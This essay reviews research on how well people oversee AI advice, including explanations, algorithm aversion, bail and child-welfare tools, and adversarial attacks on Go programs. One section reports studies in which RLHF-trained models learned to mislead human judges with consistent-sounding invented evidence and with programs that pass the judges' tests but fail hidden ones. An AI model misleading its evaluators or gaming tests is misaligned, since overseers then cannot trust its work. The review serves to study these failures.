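*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier studies in which AI explanations had seemed to help people. In each study, the AI alone was more accurate than people using it, so the explanations may have helped only by getting people to agree with the more accurate AI. To test whether explanations could do more than that, the researchers recruited 1,626 people and used AI models about as accurate as the participants. The participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

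Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For most reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a sentence or two arguing for the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were more accurate on all three tasks than either the AI or people working alone. On beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. People who also saw an explanation scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

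The highlights showed which words had influenced the AI, but they gave people little to check. A person who stopped reading at a highlighted first sentence could miss a complaint at the end of the review. Reading the whole review took only about 17 seconds, so the highlights could not save much time.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, an explanation of its answer raised people's accuracy by about five points. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews, and the researchers suggest that these people learned early to rely on the AI less.

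Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall.

### Convincing reasons for false claims

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested fluent explanations written by a chatbot instead of highlights. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. One group had no help, and the others saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or a pair of ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT was given the same passages, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

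| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who were mostly guessing. Overall, the explanation readers scored 74%, about the same as people who read the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Both groups scored below ChatGPT's 78%.

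By these figures, people judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages whenever the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and people respond as they did here. Readers of its explanations would judge about 84% of the claims correctly, and readers of the passages about 78%. But of the 50 claims the AI got wrong, readers of the explanations would judge only about 18 correctly, and readers of the passages about 27. A company that measures only overall accuracy would choose the explanations and let more of the AI's errors through.

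With two-sided arguments, people could no longer just copy ChatGPT's verdict, so they did better where that verdict was wrong and worse where it was right. They often could not tell which argument to believe. For the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, ChatGPT's supporting argument put him third and its opposing argument put him fifth. He was fifth, but people could know that only by looking it up.

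When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where a man had died and where he was buried, then listed facts that confirmed the claim. Readers could catch this contradiction without knowing anything about the man.

### Sources that few people open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The researchers gave 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. They prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the results give both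 w and c directly.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers rejected (w) | Wrong answers corrected (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 20.1% | 23.1% |

Catch rates were low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations lowered both rates, while sources alone improved both. But if Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would score about 74% with explanations and sources and 69% with sources alone. As with ChatGPT's explanations, the version that makes people most accurate overall is not the one that helps them catch the most errors.

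Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source, they corrected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open any, and they took about twice as long. Part of that difference may be because more careful people click more. Although the sources were real and relevant, people who opened them still failed to correct most of the wrong answers. Links to irrelevant or invented pages could lead people to correct even fewer by making the answers seem more credible.

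Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. Theta answered, for example, that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People corrected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Readers can check for such contradictions in seconds, but only if they think to do so. About 70% of the time, people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted.

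### Heatmaps, lists and reasoning for radiologists

Experts can check some explanations much faster than other people. A radiologist who sees which part of an image influenced an AI can look there and judge whether the spot is suspicious. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. They secretly moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category, making them wrong but plausible.

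The radiologists followed an altered AI recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own reading. When they saw it afterwards, they changed their reading towards it in 33.9% of cases, so forming an opinion first protected them very little. In a later session the AI also displayed heatmaps, which colour the areas that influenced it most, and the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The least experienced readers, who had followed the altered advice most often, improved most.

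The study may overstate how well the heatmaps would work in a clinic. The radiologists always saw them in the last of three sessions, after reading the same mammograms twice. The researchers also altered the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original reading, they would not have matched the altered recommendations, whereas when an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap fits the mistake.

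*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of written advice from GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists, who diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

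The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30% of cases with the reasoning. They did so in 25% to 31% of cases when the diagnosis came with little explanation, depending on whether that explanation was correct. With the list, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

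Much of the advantage of the reasoning over the bare diagnosis probably came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it had to reason step by step (right on 80% of cases, versus 75% when it did not) and from radiologists accepting its right diagnoses somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning. In the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, the reasoning had no clear advantage, but it kept its advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group.

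In the published example, a woman had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. GPT-4 correctly attributed these findings to a cancer of the eye that had spread, and a doctor could compare each step of its reasoning with the case. One step was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description in Spitzer and colleagues' paper gives no pathology result and mentions only that surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue.

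Details that match the scan can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul had ten readers interpret 100 chest cases with advice from ChatGPT models, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Better-written reasoning made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For one patient, the AI suggested the wrong tumour and supported it with a detailed description of the mass, and four of five readers agreed. Checking that description against the scan won't reveal the error if the right tumour can look the same.

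So a useful explanation has to contain something that readers can easily check and that would look different if the answer were wrong. The multiplication and the population figures meet that standard, but five plausible diagnoses or an accurate description of an ambiguous mass may not. How easy the checking is also depends on the reader. In Song's study, more expertise was associated with roughly half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

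### Records of what an agent did

AI agents usually explain their work with a record of their plan, actions and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how well people can check such records. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

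In the first study, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had not found the youth price and estimated it instead. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a task that an agent had finished. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so the ranking is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. It is easy to confirm that a plan is sensible, but an agent can still misread a page while following it.

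The researchers then built the checklist into the full record, with links to the evidence, and compared this version with the ordinary record on tasks where half the answers were wrong. The published percentages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. They found errors faster with the checklist, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

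The green ticks on the checklist may have caused some of this false confidence, because they appeared whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if it was wrong. Real users may also check less than these participants, many of whom did the task themselves in a browser. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Training that rewards answers for looking right

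People catch wrong explanations mainly by noticing visible flaws such as contradictions, and chatbot training may remove those flaws without removing the errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

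Suppose a rater has three minutes to judge two wrong answers about a long story, one of which includes an invented quotation. The rater misses the mistake and prefers that answer. The reward model learns that quotations get high ratings, and training makes the chatbot quote more. Nobody has checked the quotations, so invented ones are rewarded as much as real ones. If sounding right is easier than finding the right answer, the chatbot can raise its score that way. Its later reviewers have the same habits as the raters, so training has in effect taught it what persuades them too.

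*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make a model's wrong answers harder to reject. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the models' work on 250 tasks of each kind from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more when they judged correctly. For questions, the reward model learned from people's ratings. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to do the same, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

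After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models hardly became more accurate. For questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' work, so less effort does not explain the rise.

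Before training, the models often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, and people noticed. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Faulty programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the judge's first test. Models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less.

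Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs made the experiment's training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They think these bugs may largely explain a significant share of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and repeated it, they found no evidence for the original claim. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of the critique.

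The bugs affected how the models learned, not how the judges responded to the results. The experiment is therefore still evidence that people accept more errors from a model that has learned to sound right, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say models in commercial systems have already misled people. We don't know how often this happens or how much it reduces the share of errors people catch.

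## Why people overturn correct answers

Reviewers also reject many of an AI's correct answers, as the car buyers and the Python programmers did. Two well-known psychological findings about this habit seem to conflict.

### Losing faith in an algorithm, or preferring it

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own but in one experiment another person's. In three experiments, participants used application data to predict how successful past business students had been compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Before betting, some participants saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, some saw how accurate the human's were, and others saw both or neither.

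The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. In the first, its predictions of students' percentile ranks were off by 22 percentiles on average, while people's were off by 27. In predictions about airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing the human's results did not have a similar effect, although the human's errors were larger. People who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it outperform the human.

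Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. This counts against the explanation that people reject the model in the hope of a perfection only a human could achieve. But participants greatly overestimated how often either would be exactly right. Those with no experience of the airline task thought the model would predict the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, and it did so for six.

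In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the true weight) and let them revise their guesses. Some participants read that the advice was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses, both of which were true.

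The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 200 pounds would end at about 183 with the algorithm's advice and 189 with the human advice. The results were similar when participants forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. Other researchers predicted that participants would prefer the human advice in the attraction experiment.

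The two papers mostly measure different things. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, before participants had seen either make mistakes. They point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm and lose that trust when they see its mistakes.

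People can also prefer algorithms and still overturn too many correct answers. The advice in the photograph experiment was the average of 415 guesses, which deserves much more weight than one person's guess, yet people moved less than halfway towards it. Their preference for the algorithm also weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, as a reviewer of AI answers normally does.

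### Errors, expertise, tasks and control

Reviewers may not lose faith quickly in an AI that is usually right, even though their job is to look for its errors. The participants in Dietvorst's experiments saw the model miss on almost every forecast, because exact predictions were rare. An AI that is right 95% of the time gives its reviewer far fewer reasons to distrust it, and GitHub reviewers approved more AI code as they gained experience. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, a 2021 experiment, people at first took advice from a human and from an algorithm about equally often. Within a week they clearly favored the algorithm, though the researchers note that their online participants may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

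Professionals tend to discount advice more than lay people do. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly with 301 lay people. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, whether from an algorithm or a person, according to the summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), and this made them less accurate. As with the fact-checkers, the cause may have been overconfidence in their own judgement rather than a dislike of algorithms.

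People's willingness to rely on AI also depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* summarises work by Xin Qin and colleagues, who pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment, for example in predicting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred the human. They were reluctant to rely on AI to diagnose skin cancer, even though it has done at least as well as people at this, because they want a doctor to treat them as individuals.

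Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a person judging a human would respond more favourably than a person judging an AI only about 56% of the time. They argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The share of studies that find aversion is therefore a poor guide to what reviewers will do, because it depends on which tasks researchers chose. A collection of studies on medical diagnosis and film recommendations would show much more aversion than a collection on sales forecasts.

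*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly. A company could therefore let reviewers move a score only a little, which would limit the harm from a wrongful override but also limit how much of a serious error reviewers could correct.

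### Confident accusations of lying

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each judged whether ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation were true or lies. Half were lies. With each statement, they saw the verdict and confidence of a fictitious lie-detecting AI, which the researchers had set to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Participants gave their own verdict and confidence on a slider like the AI's.

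The accurate AI had an AUC of 0.90, and the people who saw its judgements had an AUC of 0.76. AUC measures how well the ratings rank true statements above lies, not how many verdicts were right, so the study doesn't show how often people wrongly overrode the AI. With the weak AI, people had an AUC of 0.57 and the AI had 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

People resisted accusations most. On a 100-point scale, they moved the accurate AI's "lie" ratings an average of 17 points towards truth, and its "truth" ratings only about three points towards lie. They moved confident accusations further than hesitant ones. This is partly arithmetic, because anyone who avoids the ends of a slider will differ most from an AI when it uses them. When the researchers pooled accusations with "truth" verdicts, the size of the changes to the accurate AI's ratings, regardless of direction, did not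 depend on its confidence.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants were reluctant to accuse someone falsely. But that alone can't explain the lower AUC. If everyone had softened the AI's accusations by the same rule, the statements would have stayed in the same order and the AUC would not have changed. Participants must have moved some statements more than others without good reason, or used the slider differently from one another.

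Participants also overrated themselves. Untrained people detect lies no better than chance, yet those with the accurate AI rated their own performance, on average, slightly above the AI's. Those who thought more highly of their own performance changed the AI's ratings more. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, an algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy, but people who could overrule it or adjust its judgements within limits brought accuracy down to about chance. Letting people adjust an algorithm may make them willing to use it, but their adjustments can still make its judgements less accurate.

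The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so the AI was right as often when its confidence was low as when it was high. People might learn to follow confident accusations from a calibrated AI if they saw how often these were right. The participants had no money at stake and did not know what would happen to the people they accused. They might have been even more reluctant if someone's job had depended on the answer.

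### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Judges in some American courts get a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age at first arrest and prior convictions, and recommended release in about 84% of cases. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

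A lenient judge will have more released defendants who get into trouble, even if the judge chooses very well whom to release. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the behaviour of those defendants shows roughly how the whole group would have behaved. The researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

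By this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' decisions raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. That share was 15.9%, and it would have been an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. This implies that only about 9% of the people in jail would have missed court or been arrested again, a lower rate than among those released, though the 9% figure has a wide margin of error.

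Angelova and colleagues found that about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They compared a stronger and a weaker group of judges, and found that both overrode the algorithm equally often and used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. They also trained a program to imitate each group's decisions using only that information, and the two programs did about equally well. The stronger judges did better than their program and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups must have come largely from information that the algorithm did not use.

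That information came mainly from a written report, because the judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people with warning signs that did predict trouble. In a survey, the weaker judges put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money.

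The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges.

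The study assumes that judges care only about the risks the law allows them to consider. A judge who released a parent so the parent could care for their children would therefore look like a poor forecaster. The researchers got similar results across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, so other aims probably don't explain most of the gap. The stronger judges also had smaller racial disparities, on average, among defendants who posed the same risk.

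### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Extra information usually misled the judges, but it protected staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from a fault in their software. The staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool scored each report from 1 to 20 based on the county's records of the family. The highest-risk reports were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

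For more than a year, a fault fed the tool some wrong data, often a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that most of those the staff had seen were right or nearly right. A score counts as "wrong" in this study if it differs from what the tool should have shown, whether or not it was a wrong prediction about the child.

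Staff investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers' visits to the families supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

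The staff could hear the call and look up the family's records, which contained the correct history even when the tool had wrongly treated it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, but they are less sure that explanations would have helped. If the tool had displayed the data behind each score, staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

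Staff may have investigated many families with mistakenly low scores without recognising that the scores were wrong. A worker who ignored the score and judged every report from the call and the records would have done the same. Staff investigated the highest-risk reports at about the same rate whatever score they saw. They did give the tool some weight, since their decisions moved closer to its scores after it was introduced. People who rely on an AI only a little are protected from its faults, but they also lose much of its benefit when it works.

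Staff declined to investigate 43% of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, but also almost a third of those that carried it correctly. Some refusals in the correctly labeled group were probably justified, since the score was only one consideration. If none were, refusing at these rates would improve accuracy only if at least four in ten labels were wrong.

The staff had an easier job than the judges in one respect, because they could check a family's history against a record, while nobody can look up whether a defendant will return to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of this kind, in which every forecaster is bound to make mistakes.

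### What training, feedback and design can change

Training can correct some false beliefs about AI. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and they expected too many perfect forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest teaching people the value of weighing information consistently, but did not test this. Showing people a comparison of track records is not enough, because most who saw one still bet on the weaker forecaster. *In Praise of Computation* reports that many people switch to an algorithm after learning something about it, but many others do not.

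The fact-checkers stayed overconfident despite constant feedback, and judges get much less feedback. Judges may hear when someone they released is arrested, but they never find out whether someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm matter, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. This is more specific than telling judges to trust the algorithm, but nobody has shown that such lessons help weaker judges improve.

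An organisation could instead let only its best reviewers override the AI. Differences in skill among the judges mostly lasted over time. A judge who seemed one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But even about 600 cases per judge were too few to measure each judge's performance reliably. A clinic whose doctors each override an AI a few times a month would need many years to find out which of them do it well.

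Pressure to follow the AI changes what people do without making them better at spotting its errors. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that explicit recommendations to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because they changed the consequences of leniency for judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

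Some overrides come from a difference in values, such as a reluctance to call an honest person a liar. An organisation can build that reluctance into the AI's threshold for accusing someone, and shouldn't try to train it out of reviewers. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed lie, a calibrated AI should accuse only when it is at least 91% sure. Reviewers need to know that the threshold already allows for the harm of false accusations, or they will allow for it again and let more liars through than intended.

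## Go programs whose blind spot was found by a trained opponent

A reviewer who knew which cases an AI gets wrong could override it in those cases and accept its other answers. The judges and the fact-checkers did not know which cases those were. Players of the board game Go come close to knowing, because researchers found a kind of position that people can judge easily but that programs far stronger than any human misjudge.

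In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. A group is dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture, even while its stones are still on the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

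KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo searches ahead. It follows a promising line of moves to a new position, evaluates that position, updates its estimates for the moves that led there, and repeats. When the search ends, it usually plays the move it has explored most.

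KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each game, the network learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won, and this makes the next search stronger. Because most of the positions it trains on come from these games, the network gets very little practice at judging shapes that KataGo rarely builds.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent would choose the same moves it would, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

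A random player loses every game to a strong one and learns little, so the researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weaker version of KataGo. When the adversary won often enough, they moved on to later versions, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring at the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. People then agree which stones are dead and remove them, but under the rules KataGo used, the computer scores the board almost exactly as it stands. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders no opposing stones. The adversary took one corner and scattered hopeless stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's territory did not count because it bordered the scattered stones.

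This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a lead of about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

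A human might also pass in such a position, expecting the opponent to concede the dead stones. But KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had turned off its options for more human-like play. The trick stopped working once KataGo searched at least 32 positions per move. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

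The researchers then trained an adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, surrounded the ring and captured it. The attack also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
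| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 128 positions. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Deeper search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes. In ten positions where it had made a losing move after searching 1,600 positions, it chose a winning move in eight after searching 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost while searching a million, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

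The adversary is a poor Go player, ranking at about the level of a novice over more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows a novice on the research team beating it convincingly. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. A ranking of players by average strength would not show that this is possible.

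Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, ring attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

### Why the ring looks safe

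Wang and colleagues built a simple position to isolate the mistake. In it, a group that is certain to be captured forms a closed ring. Swapping the colours of the stones at one spot opens a gap in the ring without changing the score, the number of liberties, the fate of any group or the best next move. But many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently, so the error must come from the ring.

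According to Wu, the network passes information from stone to stone along a group and can't detect when it has returned to a stone it has already counted. Suppose a program counts liberties by adding them up as it moves along a group. On a line of stones with three liberties, the total reaches three at the far end and the count stops. A ring with three liberties has no far end, so the total is six after two laps and nine after three. A group that is about to run out of liberties then looks safe.

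This explanation is still a hypothesis. The online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether it is complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since KataGo solves those problems only when there is no large ring. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on boards with and without a complete ring. The difference was clearest in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

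In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20, the adversary started a small group that looked dead, and KataGo gradually surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's ring of stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The researchers think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. In such games, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses just one move before its stones are captured.

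A far weaker player reviewing KataGo's moves could therefore have caught this error. But selective automation, in which a person reviews only the positions the program is uncertain about, would not have caught it in time, because KataGo stayed confident until it was too late.

### An amateur learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way. The Financial Times describes Pelrine as an American player one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine had no computer help during these games.

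Pelrine first built a small group and let the program surround it, which created the ring. Pelrine then surrounded the ring loosely, closed in before the program defended, and secured enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game. Pelrine said learning the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", according to Mezha.Media.

Pelrine also beat the program after giving it nine handicap stones, free moves at the start of the game. A professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine's net around the ring had many holes, and the program could easily have escaped or captured important stones. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

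These results raised the question of whether such programs should be called superhuman. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the project with Wang, now prefers the term "typically superhuman". Gleave also said that if researchers can't solve the problem in a game as simple as Go, they are unlikely to soon fix similar problems in chatbots, such as prompts that get around their safety rules.

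### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. Wu spent hours choosing these positions and adding similar groups with different numbers of liberties, so the network would learn to tell them apart. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move.

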